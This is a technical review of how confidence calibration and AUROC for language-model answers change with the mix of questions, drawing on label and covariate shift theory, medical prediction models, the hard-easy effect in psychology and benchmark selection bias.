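Language models show errors that cancel in this way. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They measured the model's confidence in each answer by how consistent it was with other answers to the same question. The calibration curve for all the answers was close to the diagonal. But calibration was better for people with many Wikipedia pages linking to them than for people with few. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A service whose users asked mainly about people from India or China could not rely on the overall curve.

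Chen and colleagues measure the problem with a decomposition of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the average squared calibration gap, as in the standard decomposition. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between the accuracy at a score and each question's own probability of a correct answer. Irreducible loss is what would remain if every score equalled that probability. On the balanced benchmark in the example, these losses are 0, 0.03 and 0.17, so the Brier score, which is their sum, is 0.20.

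A calibration curve does not show grouping loss, but a change in the mix of questions can turn grouping loss into calibration loss. In the example, the two losses add up to 0.03 for any mix, because the scores are equally far from the true probabilities for both kinds of question. On the benchmark, the whole 0.03 is grouping loss. With 10% or 90% easy questions, 0.017 of it becomes calibration loss and 0.013 remains grouping loss.

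For the birth dates, Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of only 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. This estimate is a lower bound and an average over everyone in the set, so it could be small even if the scores were badly wrong for groups that were rare in it. The graphs by nationality are better evidence of what could happen if the mix changed.

### When only the share of correct answers changes

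The easy-and-hard example is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of a correct answer to each kind of question stays the same. In label shift, the other standard case, the overall share of correct answers changes, but the distribution of confidence scores stays the same among correct answers and among wrong ones. A researcher could produce label shift by randomly discarding half of the wrong answers from a set of graded answers.

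The effect on calibration follows from Bayes' rule. In any population,

odds of correct at score s = [P(s | correct) ÷ P(s | wrong)] × overall odds of correct.

The ratio in brackets is a likelihood ratio, like those that doctors use with test results. Under label shift it stays the same, so only the overall odds change. With logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds,

logit of new accuracy at s = logit of old accuracy at s + (logit of new overall accuracy − logit of old overall accuracy).

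*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) attributes the general formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that a special case was known by 1979. The formula is popular in credit risk, where analysts estimate default probabilities from past borrowers and adjust them to the default rate they expect among current ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment from the distribution of the score alone, so changes in other features of the cases don't matter.

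The adjustment can be large. The next table starts from scores that are calibrated when the model gets half of all questions right.

| Score | Accuracy at that score if overall accuracy is 20% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 99% |

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. An overall accuracy of 80% multiplies those odds by four, to 16 to 1, and one of 20% divides them by four, to even odds. In each case the log odds change by the same amount at every score, but the change in percentage points depends on the score.

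*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that under label shift even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on the old population, needs correcting for the new one. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a score that equalled the true probability for every question would stay calibrated. Label shift does leave AUROC unchanged, as Tasche points out, because AUROC depends only on the score distributions for correct and wrong answers.

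The formula gives wrong results for other kinds of shift. In the easy-and-hard example, overall accuracy falls from 70% on the benchmark to 54% on the harder mix. From that fall, the formula predicts 67% accuracy at a score of 0.8 and 43% at 0.6, but the true figures are 60% and 51%. Applying it reduces ECE only from 0.12 to 0.08. On the easier mix, the formula happens to work much better and reduces ECE to 0.02.

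The scores are enough to rule out label shift here, without grading any new answers. On the benchmark, 57% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones have a score of 0.8. Under label shift, the overall share of answers with that score would have to lie between those two figures, whatever the new accuracy was. The share is actually 30% on the harder mix and 70% on the easier one, both outside that range. A share inside the range would not have proved label shift, though.

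Knowing the new overall accuracy is therefore not enough to find the new calibration curve. Tasche points out that many different adjustments match the same overall rate, and each amounts to an assumption about the shift. One he discusses multiplies every score by the same factor, with a cap at 1. In the example, this would leave an ECE of 0.03 on the harder mix and 0.06 on the easier one, which is better than the label-shift formula on one mix and worse on the other.

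The type of shift also depends on what is recorded. The change in the example is a covariate shift if the log includes the kind of each question, but a conditional shift if it includes only the scores, because answers with the same score are now right less often. A conditional shift can also happen without any hidden change of mix, for instance if the correct answer to a question changes after the answer key is written.

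In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tried the label-shift adjustment in a language-model system that answers questions using retrieved information, which may be wrong. A small classifier, trained on data where that information was right a quarter of the time, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The operator states how often the retrieved information is reliable in the intended use, and the system then shifts the log odds of the answers that come from it.

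On their own benchmark, they can mix right and wrong versions of the information for the same questions, so label shift holds exactly. When they set the stated reliability to its true value of 25%, ECE was 0.03 with one language model and 0.05 with another, and it rose steadily as they moved the setting away from that value. They then tested the system on ClashEval, a dataset of passages in which 89% of the documents had been altered. Calibration was again best at the true reliability, but it was still poor. The adjustment moved the probabilities in the right direction, but the classifier still gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. It had learned from facts in a knowledge graph, and label shift did not hold between those and ClashEval's passages.

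### Predicting effects from causes, or causes from effects

In medicine, van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the kind of shift to expect depends on the direction of cause and effect. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, whereas a diagnostic model typically predicts a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram.

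He defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism leading from cause to effect stays the same. If a clinic starts seeing older patients, the risk at any given age does not change, so the change is a covariate shift for a prognostic model. If it starts seeing more heart attacks, the symptoms of a heart attack do not change, so the change is a label shift for a diagnostic model. In a third case, another variable causes both the feature and the outcome. His example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where the common cause is presumably smoking.

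| | Effect from cause | Cause from effect | Common cause of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Survival from age | Pneumonia from temperature | Lung cancer from yellow fingers |
| What changes between clinics | The features | The outcome | The common cause |
| Calibration | Stable | Changes | Can change |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Changes | Stable | Can change |

If a study tests a model in several places and finds that calibration and discrimination both stay the same, van Amsterdam thinks the places were probably too similar for the test to show much. If only one changes, that is better evidence that the model is robust. He describes one exception, in which a prognostic model's AUROC stays constant because changes at the two ends of the risk range cancel.

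He illustrates the framework with a simulation of three settings: screening, general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients have the disease, and the result of a single test is on average one standard deviation higher in patients with the disease than in those without it. AUROC is about 0.76 in every setting. But the odds of disease are four times as high in the hospital as in screening, so a model fitted to the screening patients underestimates risk in the hospital. Hospital patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 50%. In the prognostic version, each patient's risk comes from a distribution that differs between settings. Calibration holds across all three, while AUROC changes. The paper describes the hospital as the setting with the highest risk, but the parameters it lists give general practice and the hospital the same average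 risk, one third. These two settings differ only in how widely the risks are spread, which is enough to change AUROC.

Van Amsterdam tested the framework on real models, using data from a published review of models for cardiovascular disease. The data included 342 models that had an AUROC from the original study and from at least one later validation, with 1,170 validations in all. For each validation he calculated the relative change in AUROC above 0.5. The framework predicts that this change should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance was about eight times as large for prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

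This is weak support, because only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and those 16 covered 11 models. The review also had no numerical data on calibration, so it didn't test the calibration half of the framework, which matters most for confidence scores. Van Amsterdam acknowledges both limits and says that sorting models into causal and anti-causal by their medical purpose may be too crude. Van Amsterdam doesn't acknowledge that prognostic and diagnostic studies may also differ in other ways that affect AUROC, such as how long researchers follow the patients.

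The claim that discrimination is stable for diagnostic models applies only to pure label shifts. If the severity of the disease also differs between clinics, the change is not a pure label shift, so the spectrum effect does not contradict the claim.

### What the stability of calibration requires

"Calibrated" has two meanings, which explains the apparent inconsistency between the easy-and-hard example and the claim that calibration is stable when predicting effects from causes. In that example, the kind of question affects whether the answer is correct and only the mix of questions changes, yet calibration still fails.

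Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, call a model moderately calibrated if it meets the usual definition, the one a calibration curve checks, and strongly calibrated if its predicted risk is right for every combination of predictor values. In one of their simulations, a model has four predictors with three possible values each, or 81 combinations. It gives two of the predictors too much weight and the other two too little. On 10 million simulated patients, its calibration curve lies on the diagonal, even though its predictions are too high for some combinations and too low for others.

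Van Amsterdam formally defines calibration in the moderate sense, but his theorem assumes the strong sense, which requires the prediction to equal the true probability for every feature value that occurs in the original population. The theorem also assumes that the new population contains no feature values that the original lacked. The proof is then immediate, because every error is zero and so is any weighted average of them. His simulation doesn't show the difference between the two definitions, because it has a single feature and each value of it gets a different prediction. Patients with the same score therefore all have the same feature value, so their errors can't cancel.

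The easy-and-hard score is moderately calibrated on the benchmark but not strongly calibrated, because it is wrong for both kinds of question. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unrealistic for medical models with a handful of predictors and advise researchers to aim for moderate calibration. A confidence score that condenses a whole question and answer into one number seems unlikely to achieve strong calibration for every kind of question.

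Even a strongly calibrated model can become miscalibrated when factors it leaves out change. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The researchers trained models at one hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, and tested them at the others. Because these are prognostic models, their calibration should have carried over if they were strongly calibrated and the hospitals differed only in the recorded features.

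Calibration often did not carry over from one hospital to another. Among patients treated with surgery alone at Johns Hopkins, 22% were alive and free of cancer after five years. Models trained on these patients had an average calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the five-year rates were 25% and 24%, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, where the rate was 62%. Testing only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have suggested that the models worked everywhere. The recorded features differed between hospitals (the Graz patients had fewer tumours, for example), but standards of care and unrecorded features such as genetic mutations may have differed too. Bertsimas and colleagues do not separate these causes, so their results don't refute van Amsterdam's theorem, but they suggest that its conditions may seldom hold in practice.

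### Difficulty as a common cause

Confidence scores for language models mostly resemble van Amsterdam's third case. When a wrong answer comes with a low token probability or a hesitant stated confidence, the usual cause of both is that the question is hard for the model. The low score does not usually make the answer wrong, and the wrong answer does not by itself make the score low. The mix of difficulties therefore corresponds to smoking in the lung cancer example, and neither calibration nor discrimination should be stable when that mix changes. In the easy-and-hard example, which has this structure, AUROC is 0.62 on the benchmark, 0.54 with 10% easy questions and 0.57 with 90%.

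Some scores may be closer to the diagnostic case. If a system scores the model's code by running tests on it, an error in the code can make a test fail, so the score is partly an effect of the wrong answer. Label shift would be a more reasonable assumption there, although errors on hard problems may be harder for the tests to catch.

There is some evidence that a question's difficulty influences the confidence models state. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.50 between the difficulty of 524 questions and the average confidence that a group of small models stated on them. The positive correlation makes sense only if a higher difficulty value means an easier question, as is usual in psychological testing. Individual answers often didn't show this relationship, though, because the models gave their maximum confidence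 to most questions.

Comparing answers to the same question gives stronger evidence because it holds difficulty constant. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) used several solutions to each problem and calculated AUROC separately for pairs of solutions to different problems and pairs of solutions to the same problem. For a score called the logit gap, AUROC was 0.80 for different problems but only 0.58 for the same problem. So this score mostly reflects which problems are hard for the model, and only slightly which solutions are wrong.

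The overall AUROC was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs it compares come from different problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) explains that the usual benchmark design cannot detect this because the model answers each problem only once. Every comparison is then between different problems, so a score based on difficulty alone could produce any reported AUROC.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), however, offers evidence that difficulty is not the only link between a model's stated confidence and its correctness. The paper covers four models on nine benchmarks and measures a question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other three solved it. Among questions of equal difficulty on this measure, stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.74. But the measure has only four levels and reflects what is hard for the other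 models, so two questions that all three solved could still differ a lot in difficulty for the fourth. The paper's own method, which also uses the model's record on earlier questions, raised the average AUROC to 0.79, and the paper attributes the gain to information about how hard a question is for that particular model.

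## Question difficulty and how benchmark questions are chosen

People who answer quiz questions and state how sure they are tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. In the usual experiment, each question has two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Participants choose one and state their confidence, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to the effect in 1977. They found overconfidence on questions with an accuracy below about 75% and underconfidence above that, according to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000).

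If a language model behaves the same way, its measured calibration depends on how hard the benchmark's questions are for it. Benchmark makers often choose hard questions, sometimes by keeping only those that earlier models got wrong.

### Hard and easy tests for language models

The study by Michael and colleagues covers 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six are ordinary chat models. The table shows five of the 11 on two existing tests, one of logic puzzles from the law-school admission test and one of reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. The study counted only questions that all 11 models answered in a usable format, which left 86 of 230 puzzles and 173 of 206 reading questions.

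| | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: mean confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29% | 67% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident on the puzzles as on the reading questions, although it got three times as many of the reading questions right. GPT-4o was more confident on the test where it did much worse. The puzzles were easy for o3, and it was underconfident on them. So the claim that models are overconfident on law-school logic puzzles is true of some of these models and false of others.

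The two tests differ in much besides difficulty, such as the length of the text and the kind of reasoning involved. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues wrote a new test, LifeEval, with 808 questions that all take the same form. Each gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers don't have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers.

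A question's difficulty here is one minus the best possible guess's chance of being correct. This is close to the model's own chance of being wrong, because most of the models guessed almost as well as possible. Their guesses had an average chance of 53% to 55% of being correct, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% and the true probability was 92%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between these two conditions, but confidence by only 46.

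The researchers also fitted a line for each model to show how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy does, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slopes ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3, and averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models.

Part of the reasoning models' advantage could come from memorising the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers for signs of this. There were strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of o3's, and in none of those from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. When they excluded answers with even weak signs, the average slopes were 0.20 and 0.73, but at most 45 questions remained for each of the three affected reasoning models, and o3's slope more than doubled,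 to 0.41.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o got 90% of the TriviaQA questions right, 56% of the FaVIQ questions and 35% of the SimpleQA questions. As its accuracy fell, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.32 to 0.45.

The paper also reports that large models tuned with human feedback can be worse calibrated on easier questions. The result behind this claim is narrower than a reversal of the hard-easy effect. When Chhikara added four answer options to the TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, and its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.048. On SimpleQA, adding options cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.45 to 0.04.

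Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on questions that were already easy. That cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-4o. It was wrong on about 4.5% of the TriviaQA questions with options, so even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, overconfidence could have contributed only 0.045 to its ECE of 0.083. Nearly half of the ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, which the hard-easy effect predicts for easy questions. Chhikara's prompt may have added to the underconfidence. In the version without options, its example of a well-established fact, that Paris is the capital of France, has a confidence of only 91.

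### Failure to adjust, or a statistical effect?

There are two explanations for the hard-easy effect. One is that the model has enough information to distinguish hard questions from easy ones reliably but doesn't lower its confidence enough on the hard ones. The other is that it lacks that information, in which case any score that is calibrated overall will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

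The score in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, which is always 0.8 or 0.6, has this second problem. It is perfectly calibrated at both confidence levels on the balanced benchmark. But mean confidence is 0.75 on easy questions, where accuracy is 90%, and 0.65 on hard ones, where accuracy is 50%. The model is therefore underconfident by 15 percentage points on easy questions and overconfident by 15 on hard ones.

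This happens with any imperfect score. If a score is calibrated in a population, then across the questions in that population,

slope of confidence against true probability = variance of the scores ÷ variance of the true probabilities.

In the example, the slope is 0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25, so confidence rises by 10 percentage points from hard questions to easy ones while accuracy rises by 40. The slope is below 1 unless the score equals the true probability for every question. A more informative score brings the slope closer to 1.

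Chance can exaggerate the effect further. Juslin and colleagues point out that researchers usually plot overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, against accuracy. If people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the set looks harder than it is and the people look more overconfident than they are. The limits of the confidence scale also exaggerate the effect. With two options, a person who is guessing can't state less than 50%, and one who is always right can't state more than 100%, so random error in using the scale pushes confidence up on the hardest questions and down on the easiest. When Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their data for both problems, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived mathematically when the effect occurs and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost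 all cases. Observing the effect is therefore little help in identifying what is wrong with a particular judge.

Results by benchmark, like Chhikara's, can't distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-4o's whole gap on SimpleQA was overconfidence and its whole gap on TriviaQA was underconfidence, its mean confidence would have matched its accuracy in a population with about six TriviaQA questions for each SimpleQA question, as the statistical explanation predicts.

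LifeEval provides better evidence because its accuracy figures come from life tables and so involve no luck. The prompt also states the age and the margin, which determine how hard the question is, so a model that is equally confident about margins of one year and 20 years is not using that information. The chat models were also overconfident across the whole test, with a mean confidence of 67% against an average true probability of 53%, which the statistical explanation doesn't predict. Claude Haiku 3 seems clearly to have failed to adjust, since its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. For the reasoning models, the remaining effect is small enough that noise could account for much of it.

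In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three older models science questions at high-school, college and expert level, in groups of ten. In one condition, the model answered the questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it only estimated how many it could answer correctly.

Accuracy on expert chemistry questions was below 40% in both conditions, but estimating without answering cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.31 to 0.16, Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.22 and Llama 3 70B's from 0.47 to 0.22. If the models' confidence had been too high only because they couldn't recognise hard questions, asking in a different way should have made little difference.

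But a general drop in confidence would also reduce ECE on hard questions, and this seems to be what happened with two of the models. On college biology, where all three models were right about 90% of the time or more, ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.17 for Claude and from 0.05 to 0.17 for Llama. For GPT-4o it fell slightly, from 0.05 to 0.04. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had some information about difficulty that its confidence after answering didn't reflect. The results for the other two models are weaker evidence of this.

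The two explanations suggest different remedies for a team that relies on a confidence threshold. If the model has information about difficulty that its confidence doesn't reflect, a better prompt or more training may help. If the model lacks that information, the team needs a more informative score or has to measure calibration on the mix of questions its users ask.

### Picked questions and random ones

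Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of the overconfidence people showed in earlier experiments came from how researchers had chosen the questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on cues whose reliability they have learned from experience. For instance, someone deciding which of two West German cities is larger can consider whether each has a team in the top soccer league. If only one does, that city is larger 91% of the time. A person who relies on this cue and states about 91% confidence will be well calibrated on random pairs of cities.

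People who write quizzes tend to choose questions with surprising answers rather than picking at random. One example is whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong (it's Rome), presumably because the cue that works for most pairs of cities fails here. If a test contains many such questions, people's accuracy falls but their confidence does not, because they can't tell from the question that the cue will fail.

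To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | Random city pairs | Selected general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 70.8% | 66.7% |
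| Accuracy | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | −0.9 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy when 100% confident | 90.8% | 72.4% |

The overconfidence disappeared on average, but the students were somewhat underconfident when they stated low confidence and overconfident when they were certain. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new sample of cities, overconfidence was 2 to 4 points on the random pairs and 14 to 16 on the selected questions. Juslin's 1994 study also found little bias on randomly sampled questions.

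Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They asked people to compare US states on population, voting rates and education levels. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49% respectively, and people were overconfident even though nobody had picked the questions to mislead them.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to control for differences between the two sets by choosing 50 city pairs as hard as the general-knowledge questions. Students were overconfident on these too, which suggests that the subject matter wasn't responsible. But this doesn't answer Griffin and Tversky, because keeping only the low-accuracy questions from a set on which people are calibrated on average will produce overconfidence unless people were already less confident on those questions.

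In 2000, Juslin and colleagues used existing studies to compare 95 sets of selected questions with 35 sets of randomly sampled ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence averaged 9 points and 1 point respectively. When they matched sets for difficulty, with an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones.

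Both sides therefore seem to have been partly right. Difficulty alone can't explain the overconfidence, because people were more overconfident on selected questions than on random ones of equal difficulty. But they were still overconfident on hard questions that had been randomly sampled. The matched comparison includes only 12 random sets, and Juslin and colleagues, who had long defended the sampling explanation, had collected 17 of the 35 random sets. They also report finding no study with randomly sampled questions, an accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. Such a study would have been the clearest evidence of a real bias, since random error tends to produce underconfidence at that level of accuracy.

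### Benchmarks made of questions that models got wrong

A benchmark can't show which of the best models is better if they all get nearly everything right, so its makers have a good reason to choose hard questions rather than random ones. SimpleQA's makers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong when they collected its 4,326 short factual questions in 2024. For Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of expert questions, the organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The models used as filters were bound to score badly at first, and any that stated more than a low confidence would have looked overconfident.

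An invented example shows how such a filter changes calibration. A model gives a confidence score of 0.8 to each of its answers to 1,000 candidate questions. It always answers 500 correctly, and it answers each of the other 500 correctly 60% of the time. It gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The benchmark's makers run the model once and keep only the 200 questions it missed, all from the second group. When they run it again on those 200, it gets about 120 right. Its accuracy at a score of 0.8 is now 60%, and its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.2.

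More generally, if one keeps only the questions that a model missed on one run, then among questions with the same score,

new accuracy = old accuracy − (variance of the true probabilities ÷ old error rate).

Here that is 0.8 − 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6. The variance, 0.04, is the grouping loss at that score, which an ordinary calibration curve doesn't show. If the model had had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the variance would have been zero, and the filter would have made no difference on a second run. On the balanced benchmark of easy and hard questions, the same filter would reduce accuracy from 80% to 65% at a score of 0.8, and from 60% to 52.5% at a score of 0.6.

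The second run matters because if the makers reported results from the run they used for filtering, accuracy would be zero and ECE would be 0.8. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question would get these same results on every run.

A filter also affects some models more than others. Suppose a rival model is just as accurate and also gives every answer a score of 0.8, but the questions it tends to get wrong are unrelated to those the first model gets wrong. It would still get about 80% of the 200 remaining questions right and look perfectly calibrated. It would rank above the first model on the benchmark, although the two were equally good on the original 1,000 questions. Real models share many errors, so the advantage would usually be smaller. It can also be small compared with other differences between models. In Chhikara's tests without answer options, GPT-4o had the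 lowest ECE of the nine models on SimpleQA, even though the benchmark's makers had filtered the questions against a closely related model.

The same questions may be easy for later models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) calls SimpleQA simplistic and says some models get nearly 100% of it right. A model with that accuracy has much more room to be underconfident than overconfident. The same questions could therefore make GPT-4o look badly overconfident and a later model look underconfident, even if both adjusted their confidence to difficulty in the same way.

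Models can also change which questions count towards their calibration by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that o4-mini got 24% of questions right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right. A calibration curve that includes only answered questions would therefore cover 99% of the benchmark for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined were probably among the hardest for it.

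Developers also build tests from the failures of their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on the company's Production Benchmarks, which measure how often a model avoids producing disallowed content. Models had come close to the top score on OpenAI's earlier tests, so it built these from difficult real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The warning covers only error rates, but the same selection would also distort a calibration curve.

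OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests for factual errors. One test uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for mistakes, so a new model could look better on it partly because its own mistakes occur in other conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of OpenAI's test sets, including two that don't come from user reports, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

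In the same document, results on a test built from hard cases differed from results in use. In simulated conversations with difficult users, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on that subject. The results might differ because conversations like the simulated ones are rare in practice, or because the online trial was too small to detect a change in rare cases. OpenAI said it would investigate.

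## How the mix of questions changes failure-prediction scores

Choosing hard questions for a benchmark can change AUROC as well as calibration. People often say AUROC doesn't depend on the population, and that is true under a pure label shift. Van Amsterdam gives this as the reason people sometimes call sensitivity and specificity independent of prevalence.

When users' questions are easier than the benchmark's, the wrong answers that disappear are mostly answers to hard questions. These tend to have low confidence scores, which makes them the easiest to detect. In a label shift, the wrong answers that disappear would be a random selection.

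### The same score in three populations

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets the first question right nine times, and all ten answers have a score of 1. It gets the second question right once, and all ten answers have a score of 0. Pairing each of the ten right answers with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, because the score separates the two questions. But within either question every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help in choosing among the answers.

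Suppose each question in a population is like the first (easy) or the second (hard), and the model answers each question once. The table shows counts for 1,000 questions.

| | 50% easy | 90% easy | 99% easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (easy + hard) | 450 + 50 | 810 + 10 | 891 + 1 |
| Wrong answers (easy + hard) | 50 + 450 | 90 + 90 | 99 + 9 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| Right answers with a score of 1 | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
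| Wrong answers with a score of 1 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The last row follows from the two above it, because for a score with only two values,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers with the high score − share of wrong answers with the high score).

With 90% easy questions, this is ½ + ½ × (0.988 − 0.5) = 0.74. The model and the score are the same in all three columns, but the share of errors that fall on easy questions differs. In the balanced population, nine out of ten errors are on hard questions, which have a score of 0. When 99% of questions are easy, about nine out of ten errors are on easy questions, where right and wrong answers all have a score of 1.

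A population with 10% easy questions would also have an AUROC of 0.74, so the cause is not that the questions got easier. They became more alike. To see how much this matters in general, take any score that ranks questions perfectly by difficulty but says nothing about the particular answer. Draw two questions at random, and let the model's chances of answering them correctly be p and r, with p the larger. The model gets the easier question right and the harder one wrong with probability p(1 − r), and the reverse happens with probability r(1 − p). The first outcome counts for the score and the second against it, and they differ by p − r. Averaging over all pairs gives

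AUROC = ½ + (average gap in true probability between two random questions) ÷ (4 × accuracy × error rate).

In the balanced population, half of all pairs contain one easy and one hard question, with a gap of 0.8. The average gap is therefore 0.4, and AUROC is ½ + 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.90. If the model instead had an even chance of answering each question correctly, accuracy would still be 50%, but the gap would be zero and AUROC would be 0.5.

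In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that ignores the answer completely. They drew the difficulty of 100,000 questions evenly between 0 and 1, generated ten right or wrong answers to each, and scored every answer as one minus the question's difficulty. The score still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The formula gives the same AUROC, since the average gap between two numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is one third. If difficulty had ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, the score would have been just as accurate about every question, but its AUROC would have been 0.57.

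A score that ignores the answer could still help a team decide which questions to give to a person, so Xia and colleagues' conclusion that such a score is uninformative in practice seems too strong. But it couldn't help anyone choose between two different answers to the same question. Real methods seem to have a similar weakness. When Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 language models, most of the methods gave similar scores to answers with different meanings.

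### Comparisons within and between groups

Any AUROC over a mixed set of answers splits into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within groups + (1 − w) × AUROC between groups,

where w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. A group can be a single question, a kind of question or a subject. In the three populations above, AUROC within each kind of question is always 0.5. Between the two kinds it is always 0.988, because the right answer has the higher score in 81 out of every 82 pairs. Only w changes, from 18% to 50% to 92%, and this accounts for the whole fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. ECE can change for the same reason when its bins get new weights.

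When a benchmark has one answer per question, every pair of answers that AUROC compares comes from two different questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* measures how high AUROC can get in that case from question difficulty alone. It uses 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and scores each solution by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of problems, there was only one other attempt. This score, which uses neither the text of the problem nor the solution, had an AUROC of 0.873. Published AUROCs for classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its reasoning will succeed range from 0.79 to 0.95.

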